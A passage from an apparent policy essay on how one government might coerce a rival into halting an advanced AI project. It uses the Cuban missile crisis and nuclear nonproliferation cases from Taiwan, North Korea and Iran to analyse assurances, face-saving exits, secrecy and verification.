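Patell and Guest answer a similar complaint, that reassuring an adversary concedes too much, by arguing that restraint is in America's own interest because even a war it won would probably be extremely damaging. This is a good argument for giving up the ability to destroy a rival, but a weaker one for giving up economic benefits that threaten nobody.

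### Sharing, staging and custody

The demander could instead keep working and share what it gains. In the RAND example with a cost of 10, moving 10 units from the winner to the loser would be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma, because losing would no longer be so bad. Sechser's work also suggests that payments can help. Pauly is more sceptical, because a bribe doesn't remove the suspicion that worse will follow. A promise to share future benefits has the same weakness as any other promise from a state that is growing stronger, so immediate access to medicines or AI services would be more convincing.

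Staged relief limits how much either side risks at once. The demander might lift one sanction when the rival shuts down a site and another when inspectors confirm the shutdown. This works best if each demand has its own punishment, so that a quarrel over trade doesn't restore sanctions imposed over AI. But the two sides' concessions may be hard to match, because a rival can restart a training run within days, while a company that has lost its foreign customers may need years to win them back. Lifting chip controls would be an especially awkward reward because it would give the rival the means to resume the work.

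Third-party custody puts something valuable beyond the reach of the country demanding the halt. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike a deposit of money, this arrangement could last indefinitely. It is hard to choose how much to deposit, since a sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Such a country might also be able to retake its chips by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

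The custodian has to be independent. In 2023, the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian money to Qatar in exchange for five prisoners. Iran freed them, but after Hamas attacked Israel that October, the United States persuaded Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

### Pledges not to attack

In Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would both make a formal no-attack pledge. The United States could make its pledge official doctrine and be open about its military posture. It could also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries don't expect it to subjugate them. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He sees the pledges as a basis for further steps, such as cooperation to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

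A pledge not to attack the rival's project requires less of the demanding state than a matching halt and is easier to announce. But it is hard to combine with a demand to halt, because a state can't promise never to attack a project while threatening to sabotage it. The state could promise not to attack as long as the rival remained halted, but the rival would then depend on that state's judgement of whether it had complied. Even if the rival fully believed the pledge, the pledge would protect it only from attack, because the demanding state could keep its word and still leave the rival far behind.

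## Letting the rival back down without humiliation

A rival that believes every assurance may still refuse to halt because it doesn't want to be seen giving in. If it stopped a project already underway, it would find it harder to deny that the threat had worked than a state deterred from starting one. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that the target must not lose so much prestige or self-respect by complying that it would rather suffer the threatened harm. The side making the demand can increase the threat, or it can reduce that loss by offering a way to comply without appearing to surrender. Schelling's ancient example is the Greek commander Xenophon, who charged a hill but left the enemy an escape route.

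Sometimes humiliation is part of the aim. Schelling thought Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union to comply conspicuously over Cuba, so that Moscow would learn how risky it was to test him. A government that hoped to discourage later AI projects might also want its rival to comply conspicuously, but demanding this would make the halt harder to get.

### Three audiences

The demander knows that it threatened the rival before the halt, so no cover story will fool it, and it may conclude that the rival will yield again. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States got the Soviet Union to remove its missiles and also demanded that it remove its IL-28 bombers, which Moscow had promised to leave with Fidel Castro.

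Other states judge whether the rival can be pushed around, and its allies also judge whether it will stand by them. At home, the public and the political elite can punish leaders directly. Secrecy can help with all these audiences, although some of the elite will know too much to be fooled. Engineers on a successful AI project, for example, would have reason to doubt a sudden announcement that it had run into technical trouble.

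### The secret half of the Cuban settlement

Kennedy revealed the missiles in a television broadcast on 22 October 1962, so everyone knew what he wanted. Five days later, his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. According to Dobrynin's report to Moscow, *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Robert offered that if the Soviet Union stopped work on the bases and made the weapons unusable under international control, the United States would lift its blockade and give an assurance that it would not invade Cuba.

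Dobrynin asked about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy replied that the president could withdraw them in four to five months but could say nothing about it publicly, because a unilateral announcement would damage NATO. Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, and called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". Dobrynin said the Soviet government would not accept ultimatums. Since Kennedy had just said that the United States would bomb the bases if it had to, his request differed from an ultimatum mostly in wording, but Washington gave up nothing by wording it that way, and it made the offer easier to accept.

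Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. He could save face with the public American pledge not to invade Cuba, but not with the concession on the Jupiters, which he had agreed not to mention. Two days later, he told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný that "we won" because the Americans had promised not to attack Cuba, according to minutes published in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). He even told Novotný that he had dropped his demand about Turkey.

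The secrecy mainly protected Kennedy. According to the National Security Archive, an open trade would have looked to the public and to NATO allies like "a concession to blackmail". When Khrushchev put the understanding in a letter, Robert Kennedy handed it back. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) records his explanation that such a document might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his career. As assurance, he could offer only his word, the names of two other officials who knew, and the fact that the president had kept an earlier spoken promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. The side demanding a halt may therefore also need a way to save face if it has to make a concession that its own public or allies would resent.

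Washington also kept this promise, about a month late, taking down the last Jupiter in Turkey on 24 April 1963. The National Security Archive (2023) describes how the administration disguised the trade as a "modernization" of NATO's nuclear forces, with Polaris submarines replacing obsolete missiles. It also removed the Jupiters from Italy, which the deal didn't require, to make the withdrawal from Turkey less conspicuous. Neither the air force, which dismantled the missiles, nor John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge of the removal, knew about the deal. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled telling McNaughton not to ask why he had the job, "because I'm not going to tell you".

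Secrecy made a quick settlement possible, but it had several costs:

- **Payments to an ally.** Turkey's generals were reluctant to give up the missiles. To win them over, Washington reversed planned cuts in military aid, promised early delivery of fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to visit Izmir.
- **Resentment.** Castro learned of the trade in 1963, when Khrushchev accidentally read him a document that mentioned it, and felt that Moscow had used Cuba as a bargaining token. In 1970, the former Turkish prime minister İsmet İnönü told parliament that the Americans had made a deal with the Soviet Union. Criss, in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*, concludes that the crisis damaged both superpowers' relations with these allies.
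- **Lies at home.** According to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, Kennedy lied to his predecessors, misled the press and organised a political attack on his own UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson.
- **The wrong lesson.** About two weeks after the crisis, Pentagon analysts who knew nothing of the trade credited the outcome to American decisiveness and the threat of "serious military action".

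The outcome also hurt Khrushchev. Dobrynin said the Soviet leadership took it as "a blow to its prestige bordering on humiliation", according to the website Atomic Photographers, which also says the embarrassment contributed to Khrushchev's fall two years later. He had accepted the public pledge as a way out, but it was not enough to protect him afterwards.

Nobody can tell how much the Jupiter missiles influenced Khrushchev's decision, because he also believed that an American invasion was imminent. For anyone planning a halt demand, the most worrying of these drawbacks is the lesson the Pentagon drew. Officials who remember Cuba as a victory for firmness may issue the public threat and leave out the non-invasion pledge, the private concession and the careful wording.

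### Do threats provoke resistance?

Leaders who abandon a public commitment may lose support at home, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. The prospect of this loss can make a public threat more believable, but it can also keep a rival that has publicly vowed never to stop from backing down. A threat may also anger the rival's public so much that its leaders would lose support by yielding, even if they have vowed nothing.

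Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested this second effect on an online sample of Americans. Participants read about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. Among those who read that the Chinese had attacked, 64% were willing to use force to back American claims, compared with 40% of those who read about no attack. Because an attack might also have changed people's views of China's intentions, another version compared a near miss with an accidental collision that killed the American pilot. The collision still made people want a tougher response. Resolve did not rise when the pilot instead died in a storm on a routine patrol, which suggests that honour and reputation mattered more than the loss itself.

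These scenarios involved deaths, but a demand to stop a training run might not. Dafoe and colleagues' reading of historical cases also suggests that deaths provoke people most. If so, a cyberattack that spoils a training run should provoke less anger than a missile that kills data centre staff. Pressure without deaths can still harden opinion. *Stand Up Like a Taiwanese* attributes growing defiance in Taiwan to more frequent and wider Chinese coercion, although it finds that people there differ in how threatened they feel.

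Chinese samples are more relevant to a demand on Beijing. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, report a survey experiment carried out in China in 2015 about an imaginary conflict with Japan. They compared five ways for a leader to make concessions with a baseline in which the leader simply conceded. Approval rose above the baseline if the leader did any of the following:

- turned to economic sanctions instead of force
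- appealed to China's peaceful identity
- cited the cost of conflict to China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations

Approval fell below the baseline only when the leader backed down under American military threats, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks. So the same concession could be more or less popular depending on the reason given for it.

In a survey experiment with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found substantial disapproval of a government that made empty threats, out of concern for China's international reputation. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, also found disapproval when the government didn't carry out explicit threats to use force. But their participants approved of vague bluster even when no action followed, and propaganda that linked restraint now to success later also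 raised approval. Beijing could therefore respond angrily to a halt demand and still comply, provided it hadn't promised anything specific.

Denouncing the demand as a provocation would be riskier for Beijing. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that Chinese leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. The state making the demand could treat a loud campaign in China's state media as a sign that backing down was becoming harder for Beijing.

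Publicity affects the experts who advise governments, too. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey of specialists in several countries about a hypothetical crisis with China. While the crisis was private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After the scenario introduced Chinese public opinion, they were among those most likely to conclude that China was more determined than they had thought. Chinese publicity also made the experts favour standing firm more than it made them cautious. By going public, Beijing might convince Washington that it was serious but also make Washington less willing to compromise.

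A rival that has already committed itself may still be able to back down. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, identifies three things an opponent can do to make backing down easier for a leader: reassure the other side, appeal to shared norms, or issue a counterthreat. In Quek's experiments, these strategies could reduce both the public backlash and the perceived damage to reputation. The result for counterthreats is in some tension with the Chinese reaction to American military threats. A threat may give some people a good reason to be prudent and others a reason to fight, and it is hard to know in advance which group a government will listen to.

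These experiments are about ships, planes and islands. People may feel less strongly about a training run than about territory, which would make concessions easier. This may not hold if their government has told them that AI will decide their country's future. Chinese leaders can also keep a private demand out of the news, so the public might never have the chance to object.

### Possible exits for an AI project

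A rival can back down most discreetly by presenting the halt as a domestic safety pause. Anthropic's delay of its next training run in November 2026 shows that a leading developer can announce a pause as its own decision. This approach would suit Beijing fairly well. If CNAS is right that AGI is not China's guiding goal, the government could say it was moving resources to more useful applications. The finding that Chinese people approve of restraint if it promises later success also favours this approach.

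Backing down would be more awkward for Washington. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump's reluctance to accept new guardrails reflects the same aim. An American government would have to persuade several competing companies to stop at once, and their employees and investors would want to know why. In either country, it might help to copy the Italian half of the Jupiter deal by pausing several projects together, so that the one the rival had complained about would stand out less.

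A scientific finding of danger would give a government a better reason to stop. It would be most convincing if it came from the rival's own researchers, since a warning from the demander would look like a pretext. This may be the most plausible exit for Washington, because a president who wants to win can still say that he won't let a company release something it can't control. But a finding about all advanced AI would also cover the demander's, so a demander that kept building would undermine the excuse it had offered. The excuse would also no longer hold if someone found a way to fix the danger.

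If the two governments announce a halt jointly, neither has to look like the loser. They could do so at one of their regular summits, where announcements are expected, and each could tell its public that it had restrained the other. However, the government demanding the halt would have to stop something too. A leader who wants to stay ahead might accept a joint limit on one dangerous method, such as intelligence recursion, more readily than a joint halt to all frontier work.

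A request from an international body looks more likely to help Beijing back down than Washington. UN mediation was one of the reasons that made concessions more popular in the 2015 experiment, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. Two months later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Both countries can veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council couldn't make a binding request of either without its prior agreement. In practice, this way of backing down would be a joint announcement made in the UN's name.

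Finally, the rival could trade a halt for chips or market access. Like the pledge not to invade Cuba, this would give its leaders something to show the public. The two governments already discuss AI alongside trade, so they could negotiate such a bargain in those talks. If the United States were the one halting, Trump could present better access to the Chinese market as a victory. Chips would be harder for Washington to offer. CNAS, for one, wants policymakers to ensure that American technology doesn't help China develop AI. An open trade might also teach other states that they can win concessions by starting an alarming project and then agreeing to stop.

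Beijing seems likely to find a halt easiest to explain as a domestic pause or a response to a UN request, and Washington as a response to a finding of danger or part of a trade deal. These are guesses based on what each government has said when not under threat. All five exits would be much less convincing after a public ultimatum, because everyone would know the real reason for the halt.

### Quiet halts are harder to check

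The Soviet missiles in Cuba were large and American planes could photograph them, but checking that they had been removed was still difficult. Castro refused to admit UN inspectors unless they could also monitor the closure of exile training bases in the United States. Moscow had made the bargain, but it didn't control the territory the inspectors needed to enter. The Soviet Union had also secretly brought nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba and promised them to Castro. Khrushchev's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, withheld them because he decided that handing them over would be a dangerous mistake, not because the United States demanded it.

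A quiet halt to an AI project would leave far less to photograph. The late project from the earlier model shows how this loss of evidence could outweigh the benefit of saving face. Halting leaves its owner 100 worse off on balance, before any humiliation. The figures below for humiliation and for the accuracy of the checks are invented. In this example, the demander is certain to punish an open refusal.

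| | Threat and halt both public | Threat and halt both secret | Secret threat, public halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of humiliation | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of punishment after a real halt | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of punishment after a pretended halt | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Punishment that makes halting better than refusing | 156 | 138 | 122 |
| Punishment that makes halting better than pretending | 125 | 250 | 125 |

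Secrecy makes it easier for the rival to agree to halt, because it lowers the punishment needed from 156 to 138. But it also makes cheating more attractive. At a punishment of 200, the rival would halt if everything were public but only pretend to halt if everything were secret.

The approach in the last column works best because it hides the reason for the halt but not the halt itself. A rival could announce a safety pause, shut down named sites and let outsiders confirm it, without anyone mentioning a threat. But inspectors who came only from the demander's country would reveal that the pause was forced. Mutual visits would look more normal, and Castro's counter-demand suggests that they might also be easier to accept.

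A secret bargain is also awkward to enforce. If the rival restarts its project, the demander has to either punish it without explaining why or reveal the bargain, which destroys the rival's reason for keeping to it. Fear of exposure could restrain both sides, particularly if the demander has also made an embarrassing concession. But the Kennedys' secret only had to hold until the last Jupiter missile was removed, while an AI halt might have to last for years, through changes of government on both sides and with thousands of engineers wondering why they had stopped.

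## Attempts to stop nuclear programmes that were already running

Efforts to stop nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for demanding that a rival halt an advanced AI project. Since the 1970s, governments have repeatedly told others to abandon a strategic technology they were already building, and have used sanctions, bombing, sabotage and rewards to try to make them stop. Some of those governments did stop, though often only temporarily.

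A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A country can make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. It can enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Both processes also have civilian uses, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have to check what a government is doing with them. Most governments accept these inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

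### Why sanctions rarely stop a running programme

The US Congress made the threat of sanctions over nuclear weapons programmes credible in the late 1970s by writing it into law. Nicholas Miller finds in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have since failed to halt programmes already under way, but that the threat of them has kept countries that depend on the United States from starting one. Miller used statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

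Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, finds that sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases (about 14%) once a programme had begun, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

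This is an example of the selection effect described earlier. The governments that still go ahead with nuclear programmes are mostly insulated regimes that expected sanctions and decided they could bear them.

Sanctions can still stop a programme if its government underestimated how likely or severe they would be. South Korea and Taiwan started theirs before the American laws of the 1970s, so neither expected a serious penalty. Iraq and, for a time, Iran may have given way because many countries joined the sanctions and made them more painful than expected. Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) adds that the target must also depend on the United States, and compares Taiwan with Pakistan to show why. The United States relaxed its pressure on Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistani help there.

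The NPT also came into force in the 1970s, and the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to restrict their sales, so the change in American law may not be the only explanation. Miller replies that export restrictions should have affected every country, whereas the countries that stopped starting programmes were the ones aligned with the United States. That is a good answer about the overall pattern, but it is harder to be sure why any one government stopped. As another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out, Miller mostly had to infer a government's reasons from its behaviour.

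### What attacks achieved

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack if they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. Their results challenge the view that fear of retaliation or condemnation holds attackers back, though such fears clearly mattered in some cases. For example, India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because it expected other countries to condemn the attack, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

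Of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime modestly delayed the target's nuclear programme, while those in wartime were less effective because attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American bombers left some Iraqi nuclear facilities untouched because the US government didn't know they existed.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, both in peacetime. Each programme depended on one main facility, and neither country was close to a bomb, an advantage few attackers can expect. Even so, Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after losing Osiraq, and scholars still argue about how much time the raid gained.

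Attacks on nuclear programmes have worked best long before the programmes became an imminent threat, which is also when attacks are hardest to justify. A state worried about an AI project would face the same problem. It could do the most damage while the project still depended on a few sites, but at that stage it would have the least evidence that the project was dangerous.

Nearly all these attacks were brute force. One exception was in January 1993, when American cruise missiles hit an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Saddam Hussein for obstructing UN inspectors. The strike badly damaged one part of the programme, but conflict over inspections continued, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again in 1998.

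### Rewards, and the countries that gave up

Nearly two-thirds of the countries that pursued nuclear weapons have abandoned their programmes, according to Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2019). This figure is not directly comparable to Miller's 14%, because Miller counts attempts to use sanctions, while Mehta counts countries over the whole life of their programmes. A country that withstood sanctions three times, and whose next government then abandoned the programme for unrelated reasons, would add three failures to Miller's count and one abandonment to Mehta's.

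The difference matters for AI because nuclear programmes are slow enough to allow several attempts at stopping them. If each attempt had a 14% chance of working and the attempts were independent, five of them would give about an even chance of at least one success. They aren't independent, since a government that has already endured sanctions has probably learned to live with them. Anyone trying to stop an AI project that might finish within months may have time for only one attempt.

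Mehta argues that outside incentives can persuade governments to give up their nuclear programmes. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's summary of *Delaying Doomsday*, these incentives are sanctions and rewards, and they matter most while the threat of force remains in the background. Miller thinks rewards work less well than sanctions. In the roundtable, Andrew Coe objects that the two should work symmetrically, because sanctions make continuing less attractive and rewards make stopping more attractive. He thinks rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped.

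Coe's argument is convincing, and it follows from the earlier model of the rival's choice. A reward that arrives either way gives the rival no reason to halt, and neither does an unavoidable punishment. A government that wants to trade chips for a halt must therefore be willing to withhold them if the rival continues, even when its own companies are eager to sell.

### Three governments told to stop

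The table compares what the United States asked of Taiwan, North Korea and Iran, and what it got. Iran appears twice because the demands made in 2015 and 2025 were very different.

| | Taiwan, 1977 | North Korea, 1994 | Iran, 2015 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Shut a reactor and give up reprocessing | Freeze the plutonium programme | Limit enrichment | Make a new deal, probably with no enrichment |
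| Deadline | None public | None fixed | Several, all extended | 60 days |
| Threat | Loss of American nuclear supplies and support | UN sanctions, possible strikes | Continued sanctions, possible strikes | Military attack |
| Offer | Continued cooperation | Two power reactors, fuel oil, better relations | Relief from sanctions | Relief from sanctions |
| Checks | American and IAEA inspections | IAEA inspectors at the frozen sites | Continuous IAEA monitoring | Never settled |
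| Result | Compliance, then more secret work | An eight-year freeze, then a bomb | Compliance until after the United States withdrew | No deal, then war |

### Taiwan

Taiwan began working towards a bomb after China tested one in 1964. By the mid-1970s it had a research reactor suitable for making plutonium, and American officials suspected that it was also trying to reprocess the fuel. Washington could easily pressure Taiwan because the island's power stations ran on American nuclear fuel and its armed forces relied on American weapons.

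The US State Department gave its embassy a draft of the reply it wanted from Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). In April 1977, Chiang accepted the basic demands, including the shutdown of the reactor. When inspectors returned in late summer 1978, they found signs of a secret enrichment programme, and US pressure grew. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

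The demand was harder to accept because Chiang knew that President Carter was negotiating to normalise relations with Beijing, so Taiwan was about to lose some of the protection that made a bomb unnecessary. But this also made Taiwan need American goodwill even more. Secrecy probably helped, since Chiang did not have to give way in front of his own public or Beijing.

The reactor later restarted, and Taiwan resumed work on reprocessing in the 1980s. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been spying for the CIA, left for the United States with evidence of the work. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor permanently.

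Even a protector with great leverage therefore had to stop the same country three times in 11 years, and it succeeded partly because someone inside the programme disclosed information. In 1976 the United States also pressured South Korea into cancelling its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. Both cases show that a government will halt a project it values if it needs the country making the demand more than the project. The United States and China have no comparable relationship.

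### North Korea

The North Korean nuclear crisis began when IAEA inspectors found that the country's declared plutonium production didn't match their measurements. They asked for access to two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. In spring 1994, it unloaded its Yongbyon reactor, whose fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions against North Korea and considered striking its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that American officials were "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. The threat alarmed both sides, and Washington badly wanted an alternative because officials expected a war to devastate South Korea, whose capital lies within range of North Korean artillery.

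Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, which let North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, make a concession to a respected guest instead of yielding to an ultimatum. The resulting Agreed Framework, signed that October, froze the Yongbyon reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two power reactors that were harder to use for weapons, to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until they were ready, and to improve relations. North Korea would dismantle the frozen facilities only when the new reactors were complete.

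The freeze lasted eight years, and inspectors could confirm it because they lived near the site and had seals and cameras on the equipment. It also did some permanent damage to the programme, because the two larger reactors, which could have produced far more plutonium than the existing one, deteriorated and never went into operation. A paused AI project would also lose value as its chips became outdated, though its owner could keep the weights and algorithms.

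CNAS (2019) says that North Korea violated the spirit of the agreement by secretly starting to enrich uranium, but only after the United States had failed to meet its own commitments. The new power reactors, due in 2003, fell years behind schedule. In 2002, Washington accused North Korea of running the secret programme and stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon and tested a bomb in 2006.

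The agreement with North Korea stopped the country's fastest known route to a bomb for eight years without a war, though critics can reasonably call it a failure because North Korea still ended up with nuclear weapons. It covered only particular facilities, which made it easy to check but also easy to get around. An order to shut down named data centres would have the same strength and weakness, but a rival could move AI research to another site much faster than North Korea could build an enrichment plant.

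### Iran: sabotage, then a deal

Iran built a large enrichment plant at Natanz in the 2000s despite UN demands that it stop enriching. Around 2009, the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, began making centrifuges there spin at damaging speeds. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of them, but within months it was producing enriched uranium at its earlier rate. Stuxnet came with no demand, so it was brute force rather than coercion, and it only delayed Iran's enrichment.

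By 2013, severe sanctions on Iran's oil and banks had done much to bring its government into negotiations. The United States also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. The 2015 agreement let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% normally used in weapons, and keep up to 300 kilograms of the enriched material. Iran shipped most of its stockpile abroad and switched off about two-thirds of its centrifuges. The time it would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

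IAEA inspectors monitored the declared plants continuously. If Iran objected to a visit to any other site, the agreement allowed up to 24 days to settle the dispute. That delay was probably acceptable for uranium, which leaves traces that are hard to clean up, but it would be far too long for AI. In 24 days, 10,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and the rival could move the results to another site before inspectors arrived.

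Iran kept to the limits until 2019, a year after President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored sanctions. It then exceeded them in steps, and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%. Bell et al. (2023) attribute past American success against proliferation partly to political consensus at home, which made Washington's commitments believable over the long term. The withdrawal showed that one election could quickly undo such a commitment.

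### Iran: the 60-day deadline

In March 2025, Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to propose reaching a new agreement within about two months, and threatened to bomb Iran if there was none. Talks began in April. American officials were unclear about what they wanted. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67%, and the next day said that it had to stop enriching entirely. Iran insisted on its right to enrich.

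The deadline was for making a deal, which Iran couldn't do alone. Iran could have stopped enriching uranium without a deal, but nobody had told it that this would be enough to prevent an attack. It would have had to guess the terms and get Washington to accept them in time.

On 9 June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that he was working closely with both governments to support their negotiations (IAEA, 2025). Three days later, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Trump said it was day 61 of his 60-day ultimatum. The next round of talks had been due on 15 June.

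The United States joined the attack on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It did more physical damage than Stuxnet or any earlier attack on a nuclear programme. Its effect on Iran's willingness to stop is less clear. The attack proved that the threat was real, but it also gave Iran reason to doubt that negotiating would protect it.

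### Iran at the end of 2026

The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but Iran still kept them out of the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports a ceasefire on 8 April, then on 18 June a memorandum on ending the war, and 60 days for talks on the nuclear programme and sanctions. American officials reported progress on four nuclear issues at one stage, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*, but the 60 days ended on 17 August without an agreement.

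Two wars have left the outside world knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme than before. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can't establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it didn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency also noted regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran is believed to store enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

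At an IAEA meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador to the agency argued that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses the victim with the aggressor, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

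Iran has an obvious motive to hide its uranium, so its explanation may be partly an excuse. But the fear is reasonable, because an inspector who located the stockpile would also have located a target. The threat of attack meant to make Iran comply also makes it dangerous for Iran to prove its compliance. An AI developer whose data centres had already been attacked would have the same reason to keep inspectors away.

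Diplomacy has not ended. By the end of October, Vice President JD Vance had written to Tehran to propose direct talks. In early November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported renewed contacts. But on 12 November, Trump said the United States didn't need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters. In early December, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Washington could earn Iran's trust by meeting seven demands or by taking smaller steps first.

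The war has also harmed the United States, which made the threat. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the November elections. Trump still defends the bombing, saying that in the long term "it's the only answer". The Arms Control Association thinks he is unlikely to escalate again because both parties would object. If Iran shares that view, it now finds American threats less credible than it did in 2025, even though Washington has carried them out twice.

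### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI project resembles a nuclear programme in several ways. Both depend on large facilities and on equipment that few countries can make, which outsiders can watch, restrict or bomb. Both have civilian uses that give a government an honest reason to refuse a complete halt. Both can also be restarted after a halt, because the people involved keep their knowledge. A nuclear programme becomes harder to bargain away as it matures, because its owner must do more to prove that it has given up the option of a bomb. In the earlier model, the late AI project is also harder to bargain away than the early one, but the reason is that its remaining cost is lower.

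One difference is that governments ran the nuclear programmes in Taiwan, North Korea and Iran, and the weapons work earned no money. Private companies run most AI projects and sell the results, so a halt would hurt customers and shareholders as well as the state. This doesn't always make an AI project harder to stop, because a company that needs foreign chips, investors and customers is more exposed to sanctions than the Yongbyon reactor was. But the government has to decide whether to meet the demand, and it may be less exposed than its companies.

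In 2015, Iran could ship its uranium stockpile to Russia, and inspectors could measure what remained. Handing over an AI model's weights would not prove that a rival had given up the model, because it could have kept a copy. Demands about AI therefore have to focus on chips, which are the physical part of the project and so the part most like uranium.

Nuclear negotiators also had a fairly stable idea of what they were trying to prevent. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a test explosion is hard to miss. There is no agreed threshold for when an advanced AI project is complete. Negotiators could instead limit the number of operations in a training run, as they limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67%. But uranium enriched to that level does not become more dangerous over time, whereas a fixed limit on training would permit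 more capable models each year as algorithms improved.

The legal position is also different, because Iran and North Korea had promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons. Other governments could therefore present their demands as enforcing an existing promise. The IAEA already had inspectors, equipment and decades of experience. A government demanding a halt to an AI project would have to create both the obligation and a way to check compliance at the same time, probably in a crisis.

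An attacker would have one less reason to hold back from bombing a data centre than a nuclear site, because the attack would release no radioactive material. After the strikes of February 2026, the IAEA (2026) immediately concentrated on possible radiological emergencies.

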